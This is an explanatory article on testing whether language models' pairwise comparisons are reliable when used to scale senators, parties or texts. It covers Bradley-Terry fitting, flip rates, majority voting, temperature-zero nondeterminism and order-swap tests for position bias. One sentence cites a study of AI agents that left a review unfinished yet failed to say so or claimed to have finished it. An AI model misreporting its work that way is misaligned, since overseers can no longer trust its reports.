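# How to check whether a language model's pairwise judgements are reliable

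## From pairwise answers to a scale

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it can answer questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, political scientists have used these models as measuring instruments. They ask the model which of two things has more of some quality, repeat the question for many pairs, and fit a set of numbers to the answers. Researchers have used this method to place United States senators, European parties and American government agencies on a line from liberal to conservative, and to score texts for how negative or fearful they are. The things compared are the *items*, each answer is a *pairwise judgement*, and the fitted numbers, one per item, make up the *scale*.

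The procedure produces a scale from any set of answers. If the model chose at random for every pair, some senator would still rank as the most liberal and another as the most conservative. Researchers therefore check the pairwise answers as well as the scale.

### Why researchers ask about pairs

The obvious alternative to pairwise comparison is to ask the model to rate each text with a number. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five models to rate each item in three collections of American political texts from 1 to 9. The ratings bunched on a few values. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, gave either a 1 or an 8 to most of the campaign advertisements it rated for negativity. The models also spread the same texts differently across the scale, so not all of their ratings can be accurate.

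Pairwise questions avoid one problem with ratings, which is that a 6 means little until somebody has defined a 5 and a 7. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, gives this as a reason for using pairs, since the answers do not depend on whatever scale the model applies when it produces numbers. Wu adds that each question gives the model only one task, and that statistical models can turn the answers into continuous scores.

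A full ranking would also avoid the numbers, but to rank a hundred names, a model has to keep track of all of them through one long answer, without dropping or repeating any. The result gives only their order, not how far apart they are. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to place European parties from left to right, and they preferred pairs to rankings for that model.

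Human coders do better comparing pairs of texts than rating them, but Licht and colleagues found mixed evidence that language models do too. Comparing pairs worked better than simply asking the model for a number. However, a model computes a probability for every possible rating before it gives one, and when the researchers averaged the ratings from 1 to 9, weighting each by its probability, direct scoring matched or beat pairwise comparison. They measured each method by the rank correlation between its ordering of the texts and one derived from human judgements (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). With Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and five worked examples in the prompt, pairwise comparison reached 0.87 on the advertisements and weighted ratings reached 0.92. On congressional statements scored for grandstanding, the figures were 0.56 and 0.66.

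Weighted ratings also require far fewer judgements than pairwise comparisons. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so the 3,499 congressional statements would make over six million pairs, and researchers with that many items have to compare only a sample of them. But the weighting requires the model's probabilities, and companies often restrict access to these. When Licht and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the company's interface typically left out the probability of at least one possible rating for more than 90% of the texts.

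This comparison also doesn't show whether weighted ratings would do as well when the model sees only names, as in the studies of senators, parties and agencies. Licht and colleagues gave the models whole texts to read. With only names, the model has to answer from what it learned in training, and this is where worries about missing knowledge and memorised answers are greatest.

### The senators study

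The studies of parties and agencies took their design from *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (Wu, Nagler and colleagues, 2023). Wu and colleagues paired each of 102 senators from the 116th Congress (2019–2021) with every other, which gave 5,151 pairs. For each pair, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 which senator was more liberal or more conservative. They ran the full set three times and collected 15,453 answers. When the model did not choose between two senators, they recorded a tie and credited each with half a win.

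The wording was minimal. In the later study of agencies, which follows the same method, Wu's prompt read "Which agency is perceived to be more liberal", followed by the two names. The word "perceived" matters because agencies cast no votes, so a model can have learned about their politics mostly from what people have written about them. Wu therefore groups such scales with expert surveys, which also record perceptions, rather than with measures based on behaviour such as votes. Di Leo and colleagues interpret their party scale similarly, as reflecting a party's reputation more than its policies.

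A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered its training data. ChatGPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, so its training data could cover the whole of the 116th Congress. Wu's agencies study concerned the mass layoffs of federal employees in 2025. Experts questioned afterwards would have known which agencies had been affected, so Wu chose three models released before the layoffs began, whose judgements could not reflect the outcome.

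The other setting is *temperature*, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. At a temperature of 1, the program draws the next word according to the probabilities the model has computed, so if "Sanders" has a probability of 80%, it appears in about eight answers out of ten. As the temperature falls towards 0, the program picks the most probable word more and more often, until the answer hardly varies. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so their three runs could give different answers to an identically worded question.

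ChatGPT-3.5 is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models are better at this kind of task. Di Leo and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both placed European parties more accurately than GPT-3.5 did. The September 2023 version of the senators study reports on ChatGPT, but Wu, writing in 2025, describes the study as using GPT and two Llama models of different sizes. Error rates measured on ChatGPT-3.5 should not be applied to current models, but the design of the checks still applies because it depends on the form of the data, not on which model produced them.

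Besides the liberal-conservative scale, Wu and colleagues made scales of senators' support for gun control and for abortion rights, which were the first of their kind. The liberal-conservative scale could be compared with established scores based on senators' votes, and it correlates strongly with them. A researcher who measures something for the first time has no established scores to compare with and has to judge the scale largely by the patterns in the answers, so the checks matter most in that case.

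### The Bradley-Terry model

*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), traces the practice of turning pairwise answers into scores to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that subjective qualities could be measured from comparisons. In Thurstone's model, each item has a fixed position on a line, but the judge perceives that position with some random error, so two items that are close together sometimes swap order. The more often they swap, the closer they are. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a mathematically simpler version in 1952, which the senators study and its successors use.

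In the Bradley-Terry model each item $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ equals $s_i - s_j$. Two items with the same score each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance of winning, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and researchers set the zero point wherever it is convenient.

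Suppose a model judges three items, A, B and C, ten times per pair. It prefers A to B in 8 answers, B to C in 7, and A to C in 9, so A has 17 wins, B has 9 and C has 4. The fitting program uses maximum likelihood, which means it finds the scores that make these answers as probable as possible. It starts from a guess, calculates how many wins each item should have under that guess, raises the scores of items that won more than expected, lowers the scores of those that won fewer, and repeats until the expected wins match the actual ones. With B's score fixed at 0, A's score is 1.38 and C's is −0.84.

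| Pair | Wins in 10 answers | Difference in fitted scores | Fitted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 1.38 | 80% |
| B over C | 7 | 0.84 | 70% |
| A over C | 9 | 2.22 | 90% |

Two numbers (the positions of A and C relative to B) have reproduced three results almost exactly. The distance from A to C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and the model's answers could easily have broken this rule. With 102 senators, 101 free numbers have to account for 5,151 pairs, so there are many ways the answers could fail to fit.

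The fit depends only on each item's total wins, so when every pair is compared equally often, the items are ranked by their number of wins. The spacing is harder to interpret. If A had won every comparison with B and C, no finite score would have been high enough for A, because raising it further would always have improved the fit slightly. The scores are finite only if the items cannot be divided into two groups where one group wins every comparison with the other. The distances on the scale therefore come from upsets and ties. If a model always gave the same answer for each pair, and its answers never contradicted each other, they would give an order but no distances.

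The unit of the scale also depends on temperature, at least in the simple case where the answer is a choice between two words. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are 80% and 20%, the odds are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, and their logarithm doubles. This happens to every pair, so halving the temperature doubles every distance on the scale without changing the order. A senator's score of 2 may therefore not mean the same thing in two studies that used different temperatures.

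Much of the AI industry relies on the same arithmetic. Developers who want to know which of two systems writes better answers often have a third model choose between them, and then turn the choices into a ranking. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models from the votes of human visitors in a similar way. The formula also enters training. Developers build a *reward model*, a network that assigns a score to a piece of text, from pairs in which somebody has marked the better one. As Licht and colleagues set out, training adjusts the network so as to reduce

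$$-\log P(\text{better text beats worse text}),$$

where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the network's two scores. Developers then use those scores to steer a language model towards the answers people prefer. If a model supplied the choices and had a habit of favouring the first answer it saw, the habit would pass into the rankings and the rewards.

### Reliability and validity

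*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated. *Validity* is the degree to which it captures the quality it is said to measure. Classical test theory, the older statistical theory of examinations, makes the first notion exact. It splits an observed score $X$ into two parts, $X = T + E$, where $E$ is random error that averages out to zero over many repetitions. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that does not come from error:

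$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

$T$ is the average result one would get by repeating the measurement forever under the same conditions. It is usually called the "true score", which can mislead because $T$ includes any constant bias. Such a bias does not average out, so it leaves reliability unchanged or even raises it. Truong and Koyejo point out that a model acting as a judge can be highly reliable and still be invalid if it consistently prefers longer answers. They recommend a temperature of 0 to remove random variation from a judge's answers, which is sensible for reliability but does not address the bias.

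A scale can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model always chooses the senator named first, and a researcher works through an alphabetical list, so that the earlier name comes first in every pair. Lamar Alexander, at the head of the list, wins all 101 comparisons, and Todd Young, at the end, wins none. The researcher repeats the exercise three times and gets the same 5,151 answers each time, but the resulting scale only ranks the senators alphabetically.

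Validity is harder to establish, because it can't be calculated from the answers. *Validity*, a chapter in the web edition of the same Stanford textbook, defines a measure as valid if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause the differences in scores. The chapter's example is a coding test whose questions came from a popular tutorial website. The highest-scoring models are those that had the website in their training data. Their scores are reproducible and pass every internal check, but the differences between models come from memorised solutions rather than programming ability.

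If a model's answers to the same question vary at random, they cannot reflect ideology or anything else. Reliable answers may reflect ideology, but they may also reflect something else.

### Three ways the answers can fail

The simplest failure is that the answers are random. If the 15,453 answers about senators were coin tosses, each senator would win about 151 of 303 comparisons, with a typical deviation of about 9. The luckiest of the 102 might win 173. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data would put the top senator only about 0.6 above the bottom one, which corresponds to winning 64% of the time. A scale that narrow would be suspicious. Randomness confined to some of the pairs is much harder to detect. A model may know the famous senators well and guess about the obscure ones, and its answers about the famous ones will still spread the scale to a plausible width. Di Leo and colleagues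 warn of this problem where information is scarce, because models tend to give implausible answers there with great confidence. Such a *hallucinated judgement*, a confident choice between two items made without relevant knowledge of them, looks like any other answer.

Answers can also depend on the form of the question. The alphabetical scale is an invented example of a real tendency called *position bias*. Truong and Koyejo report that some models lean towards the first option and others towards the last. Wording can have a similar effect. For example, a model may name the same senator when asked which of two is more liberal and when asked which is more conservative. Unlike random errors, these do not cancel out as answers accumulate, so collecting more answers will not reveal them if the wording and the order of the names stay fixed. A single scale can also reflect both knowledge and form.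 The model may give the same answer about a socialist and a conservative Republican in either order, and choose by position only when comparing two moderates.

The remaining failure is that a model may copy published scores. Political scientists calculate scores for every senator from their votes, and the best known, NOMINATE, are free to download. A model that had memorised the NOMINATE table could answer every question about ideology by comparing two scores. Its judgements would stay the same when a question was repeated or the names were swapped, and they would never contradict one another. They would also agree almost perfectly with NOMINATE, which a researcher might well mistake for the best evidence of validity.

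Such a scale would measure ideology as well as NOMINATE does, but it would add nothing to the published table, and its agreement with the table would not be evidence that the model can weigh what is known about a politician. The problem is worse for a quality that nobody has measured before. A model asked about gun control might rely on the same memorised ideology scores, or on one lobby group's ratings, and the researcher would then be giving a new name to an existing measure.

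## Asking the same question repeatedly

Researchers can test a model for random answers by putting the same question to it many times and counting the replies.

### The test on a single pair

Suppose a researcher asks a model 50 times whether Joe Manchin or Susan Collins is the more liberal senator, to see how consistently it names Manchin. The researcher starts a new conversation each time, because a model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including its previous answers. The model version, wording, order of names and temperature stay the same. Some services store replies and return the stored copy when a request is repeated, which would look like perfect agreement, so the researcher turns this feature off where possible. The researcher then counts the answers for each senator and the ties.

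The *flip rate* is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. With $N$ answers, of which $n_A$ favour the first item, $n_B$ favour the second and $n_{\text{tie}}$ are ties,

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}.$$

If the model names Manchin 43 times and Collins 7 times, the flip rate is 7/50, or 14%. The rate can't exceed 50% when there are two possible answers, or 67% if the model can also answer with a tie.

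*Entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over all the possibilities. If $p_o$ is the share of answers with outcome $o$, then

$$H = -\sum_o p_o \log_2 p_o.$$

Entropy is 0 bits when every answer is the same, 1 bit for an even split between two answers, and 1.58 bits for an even split among three. The 43–7 split has an entropy of 0.58 bits. If the seven minority answers were four for Collins and three ties, the flip rate would still be 14%, but the entropy would rise to 0.72 bits.

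A binomial test checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the counts. In 50 tosses, a fair coin gives a split of 43–7 or more, in either direction, about once in five million attempts, so the model clearly favours Manchin. A split of 33–17 or more occurs 3.3% of the time, and 32–18 or more 6.5% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the model therefore has to give the same answer at least 33 times in 50, which is a flip rate of 34% or less.

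That threshold works for one pair but needs care with thousands, because some will pass by chance. If a model chose at random between the senators in each of the 5,151 pairs, about 170 pairs would still pass. The senators study used three repetitions, which is too few to test a single pair, since three random answers all match a quarter of the time. Three repetitions can only show how often the model changes its answer on average across pairs.

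Flips are not necessarily errors, either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they are expected between items with similar scores, and the 43–7 split corresponds to a score difference of 1.8. Frequent flips between items that should be far apart, such as a socialist and a conservative Republican, would suggest that the judgements are unreliable.

### How often models change their answers

*The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) used the most repetitions per question. It tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks from ten categories such as writing, coding and ethics. Each task came with two answers, one written by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. Each model compared each pair of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1, choosing one or declaring a tie.

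The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were near the mean. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, while each model's flip rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions (28%). The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie. According to Yagubyan's table of results, the most common answer made up fewer than 33 of 50 answers on five questions for GPT-4o-mini and six for GPT-4.1-mini.

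The two models were often unstable on different questions. On one mathematics task, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 0%. On the ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini never changed its answer, while GPT-4.1-mini had an average flip rate of 27%. A pair that one model judges consistently may get different answers from another model on repeated runs, so a researcher who changes models has to repeat the test.

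These figures probably overstate how often a model would flip on an ordinary set of pairs. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and when the models rated them separately out of ten, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4. An ordinary set, such as pairs drawn from a list of senators, contains many pairs that are much further apart.

The flip rate also combines chance with any position bias, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers from trial to trial. A model that always picked the first answer would change its choice whenever the order changed, giving a flip rate of about 50% without any randomness of its own. The two causes are hard to separate afterwards because the paper uses the letter A both for one particular answer and for whichever answer came first. To measure chance alone, a researcher has to keep the order fixed.

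Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did keep it fixed, and used newer models. Four judges compared chatbots' answers with a reference answer, ten times each, at temperature 0. Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which gives higher numbers: the 43–7 split would count as 25% instead of 14%. Even so, the rates were mostly low. On one or both of two standard sets of questions, they were:

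| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

As with the older models, the instability was concentrated in a small share of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In about a quarter of the others, only one run differed from the rest, and the remainder were more evenly split. Ayyagari did not turn off response caching, so the true rates of instability may be higher, and some of Haiku's consistency may come from cached replies.

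Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 17 judges three to five times per question at temperature 0 and compared each run's verdict with the majority verdict. Agreement averaged 97% on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled by human experts, and 95% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99% on both, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 98% and 99%, and GPT-5.4 reached 97% on both.

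A still newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was similarly stable on a task that was not pairwise. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), it classified AI agents that had left a review unfinished by whether they admitted this, failed to mention it, or claimed to have finished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of them. A single verdict matched the majority verdict for that case 97.7% of the time.

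The prompts for all of these judges included the texts being compared, so their low flip rates may not hold for questions that give only names.

### Taking a majority vote

An obvious remedy for flips is to ask several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose a model names Manchin with probability 0.7 each time, and the answers are independent draws. Manchin wins an 11-vote majority if he gets at least six votes, which has a probability of

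$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92.$$

Voting helps much less when the model is nearly indifferent:

| Chance of the more common answer in one trial | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 86% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 answers to each question and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single answer matched 86.6% of the time. On average, about three answers were enough to match 90% of the time, and 11 were enough for 95%, but the number needed varied widely between questions. For the 14 questions with a mean flip rate below 10%, three answers were enough to reach 95%. For the other 15, it took 15 answers to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%.

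Asking about every pair 11 times is therefore more than most pairs need and not enough for the rest. With 102 senators, it would take 56,661 questions, while the senators study used 15,453. Yagubyan suggests five to ten trials per question to find the unstable ones, then 20 to 50 trials on those.

A researcher who wants to place items on a scale may not need majority votes. Voting turns a 43–7 split and a 26–24 split into the same result, one win for the more common answer, whereas the Bradley-Terry model can use the full counts. Majority votes are more useful when each verdict matters by itself, such as when comparing the model's choices with an expert's, pair by pair.

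Voting also doesn't correct a constant bias, and can make it stronger. Suppose a model has no information about two senators but picks the first name 70% of the time. The majority of 11 votes will then be for the first name 92% of the time. If a model has learned something false about a senator, voting reinforces the mistake in the same way.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons with known correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. They also estimated the correlation between errors in repeated answers to the same question, where 0 means that one wrong answer has no bearing on whether the next is wrong, and 1 means that the answers to a question are either all right or all wrong. The correlation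 was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models, so five votes from the same model gave little more information than one on most questions. For the larger MiniMax models, it was between 0.66 and 0.71.

Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of their 17 judges on MT-Bench but also had the strongest position bias. A repeat test in a fixed order would have ranked it first despite this bias.

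### Why temperature zero is not a solution

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three significant digits would get 1,000 if it added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because it would round 1,004 to 1,000 at each step. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010.

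A commercial service processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the last digits of a model's probabilities. This usually makes no difference, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that it can reverse the order of the two leading options when they are almost equally probable.

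The effect is larger for long outputs, because each word is another chance to diverge and a divergence may change everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can now get the same guarantee from standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that tests of 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and exactly one in deterministic mode. Users of a commercial service depend on what the company offers. Anthropic, for example, does not let users of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 set the temperature to 0, because any value other than the default produces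 an error.

Yagubyan repeated the experiment at temperature 0, with ten trials per question. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. But if the order of the answers was still random, as in the main experiment, position bias may have caused some of them. Ayyagari kept the order fixed, so those results are better evidence that some variation remains at temperature 0.

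Ten identical answers at temperature 0 count as only one piece of evidence, because they repeat the same calculation. The program picks the more probable option whether its probability is 51% or 99%. If a researcher treated the answers as ten separate trials in a binomial test, the p-value would be about 1 in 500, even though the two options might be almost equally probable. Counting them as ten comparisons in a Bradley-Terry model would shrink the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the scores, to about a third of their proper size. Temperature 0 makes a result easier to reproduce, but it hides how close each decision was.

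### Reading the probabilities directly

If the service reveals the model's probabilities, a researcher can read them directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. Suppose the model must reply with a single letter, A or B, and gives A a probability of 0.80, B a probability of 0.12, and everything else 0.08. Excluding everything else, A's share is 0.80/0.92, or 87%, so the expected flip rate at temperature 1 is 13%. This takes one request, whereas 50 repeated answers split 43–7 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26% for the flip rate. The log odds, $\ln(0.80/0.12) \approx 1.9$, also estimate the difference between the two items' Bradley-Terry scores.

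The probabilities also show which answers rounding could change. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models repeatedly on the same questions while varying the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The researchers suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate the instability.

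Verdicts with high probabilities are also more stable in political data. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a judging system called JEV on comparisons from published political science studies. Swapping the order of the two statements changed JEV's verdict in 37% of the pairs where its chosen answer had a probability below 0.5, and in practically none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 0.95.

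Using the probabilities can also make the judgements more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most probable answer with the kind of weighted average that Licht and colleagues used for ratings. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B explained its reasoning before choosing the better of two texts, averaging raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 68.9% to 74.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 88.6%.

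The method is less informative when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict, which then has a probability close to 1. Wang and colleagues found that asking for reasoning narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on the same benchmark from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second attempt might produce different reasoning and the opposite verdict, with an equally high probability. The researcher has to go back to asking such a model repeatedly, at a temperature above 0, and let it write new reasoning each time.

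## Swapping the order of the two items

To detect position bias, the researcher has to ask the question again with the items swapped. Repeating it in the same order cannot reveal the bias, because a model that always picks the first item gives the same answer every time.

### How the swap test works

The researcher asks the model whether Manchin or Collins is the more liberal senator, then asks again in a new conversation with the names swapped. If the model names the same senator both times, the order made no difference. If it picks the senator listed first both times, or the one listed second both times, its answers contradict each other. *Order-swap disagreement* is the share of pairs with contradictory answers. It is 100% for a model that always picks the first item. Some studies that allow ties also count a pair if the model picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

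A model's answers can also differ between the two orders by chance. A model that names Manchin 86% of the time in either order will give different answers in 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of swaps, but it would do so just as often if the researcher repeated the question without swapping. Researchers therefore need to measure disagreement both with and without the swap, because only the additional disagreement with the swap comes from the order. With two possible answers, chance alone produces at most 50% disagreement on average, so a rate well above that indicates position bias.

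The direction of the contradictions can also reveal position bias. A model without this bias should pick the item shown first in both orders about as often as it picks the item shown second in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted both outcomes for three models that compared text summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the summary shown second both times on 68 pairs and the one shown first both times on 38, a modest imbalance. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 794 and 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

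### How much the order matters

Norman and colleagues ran their repeat test in both orders, with little or no reasoning before each verdict. Six of their 17 judges show the range:

| Judge | Runs matching the majority verdict (MT-Bench) | Order-swap disagreement (MT-Bench) | Order-swap disagreement (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
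| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.3% | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B hardly ever changed its answer between runs, but swapping the two items changed it on almost a fifth of the MT-Bench comparisons and over a third of the JudgeBench ones. MiniMax M2.7 changed its answer after a swap about as often on MT-Bench, but chance explains much more of this. Its runs differed from the majority verdict 5.7% of the time, so two runs of the same question would disagree on roughly 11% of comparisons. The same calculation gives about 1% for Qwen, so nearly all of its changes after a swap come from the order.

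Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, defined as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and MiniMax M2.7 0.020. The exact values are doubtful because, without ties, a score of 0.192 would require contradictory verdicts on at least 38% of comparisons, twice the rate in the table. Ties might explain the mismatch, since they reduce the first answer's share of wins without favouring the second.

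Some small models do much worse. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The rate of disagreement between the two orders was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The judges could also declare a tie, so choosing at random among the three verdicts would have produced a disagreement rate of 67%, which is lower than Llama 3 8B's.

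Disagreement between the two orders is far more common when the items are close in quality. Feng and colleagues built an easy set of comparisons, with answers from models of very different ability, and a hard set, with answers all from a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's disagreement rate was 7% on the easy set and 25% on the hard one, and GPT-5-Chat's was 14% and 44%. Graduate students who judged a sample of the same questions had rates of 14.5% and 33.2%. However, different students judged the two orders, so the students' rates include ordinary differences of opinion as well as any position bias.

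A model may also favour the first item on one task and the second on another. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but Yagubyan reports that the first answer won most of the model's votes on 21 of 29 questions (there is some doubt about this because the paper uses the letter A ambiguously). Judges also differed from one another in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers. Most of the eight leaned towards the version labelled B, but Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards A and GPT-5.4 had no clear preference. Researchers therefore have to run the swap test on their own items with their own prompt.

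### Estimating errors without an answer key

Contradictions can also help to estimate how often a model is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, starts from the assumption that one item in each pair really is better, and that every verdict has the same probability $e$ of being wrong. If errors in the two orders are independent, then

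$$P(\text{both right}) = (1-e)^2, \quad P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2, \quad P(\text{disagreement}) = 2e(1-e).$$

With an error rate of 10%, the verdicts from the two orders differ on 18% of pairs, and both are wrong on 1%. The swap test cannot detect an error that occurs in both orders, because the verdicts match.

To allow for position bias, Li uses one error rate, $e_+$, for when the better item comes first and another, $e_-$, for when it comes second. The formula for disagreement becomes

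$$P(\text{disagreement}) = e_+(1-e_-) + e_-(1-e_+).$$

A model that always picks the first item has $e_+ = 0$ and $e_- = 1$, which gives 100% disagreement. Swapping the two rates gives the same disagreement, so the level of disagreement alone cannot show which rate is higher. The direction of the contradictions could show this, but Li's scoring loses it by recording every contradiction as a zero. Li instead asked about each pair up to three times in each order and fitted the two rates to different combinations of the answers.

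The experiment tested six models on 100 texts of each type, including advertising slogans, short poems and scientific abstracts. Li also used two types of meaningless text. The 100 poems make 4,950 pairs. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1 and had to answer 1 or 2.

Li estimated $e$ by simulation rather than directly from the disagreement rate. Each text gained a point for every opponent it beat in both orders, lost a point for every opponent that beat it in both, and got nothing when the two orders disagreed. If the model made no errors, the best of 100 poems would score 99, the next 97, and so on down to −99. Errors pull the scores towards zero. Li simulated the scores for a range of error rates and chose the rate at which they fell short of the ideal sequence by the same amount as the real scores.

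The table gives the fitted error rate for each model, with the observed order-swap disagreement in brackets:

| Model | Slogans | Poems | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) | 7.5% (27.9%) | 13.0% (39.0%) | 9.0% (32.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0% (24.0%) | 4.0% (13.8%) | 6.0% (20.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.0% (47.3%) | 8.5% (27.8%) | 14.5% (45.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% (88.0%) | 16.5% (48.3%) | 33.5% (77.0%) |
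| Grok 3 mini | 4.5% (18.4%) | 4.0% (13.3%) | 7.0% (21.7%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.5% (18.3%) | 2.5% (10.7%) | 4.5% (19.7%) |

Li fitted a separate rate for each order. The two rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points for Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen. The gap was larger for ChatGPT on poems (15.5% when the better poem came first and 10% when it came second) and largest for Gemini on slogans (41% and 29.5%). Li concludes that the two rates are generally similar.

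### Testing the equal-error assumption

Li's figures do not fit the equal-error formula. For ChatGPT and poems, an error rate of 13% predicts disagreement on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 22.6% of pairs, but the observed rate was 39%. Three runs all came within 0.1 points of 39%, and with 4,950 pairs, chance could account for a difference of only a point or two. Solving $2e(1-e) = 0.39$ gives an error rate of 26.6%, about twice Li's estimate. Using separate error rates of 15.5% and 10% gives a prediction of 22.4%, which is no closer. For every entry in the table, observed disagreement is between 1.7 and 2.3 times what the fitted error rate predicts.

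A likely reason is that most errors occur in close pairs. ChatGPT's top poem scored 98 out of 99. If every verdict had a 13% chance of being wrong, we would expect the best poem to score only about 73. The model must therefore have contradicted itself mostly on pairs that didn't include that poem. This fits the large difference that Feng and colleagues found between easy and hard comparisons.

Errors in close pairs also distort the scores less. For example, a poem in the middle of the ranking should beat the ten poems just below it and lose to the ten just above. If the model contradicts itself on all 20 pairs, the poem misses out on ten points but also avoids losing ten, so its score stays the same. Li's method infers the error rate from the scores, so it underestimates errors of this kind.

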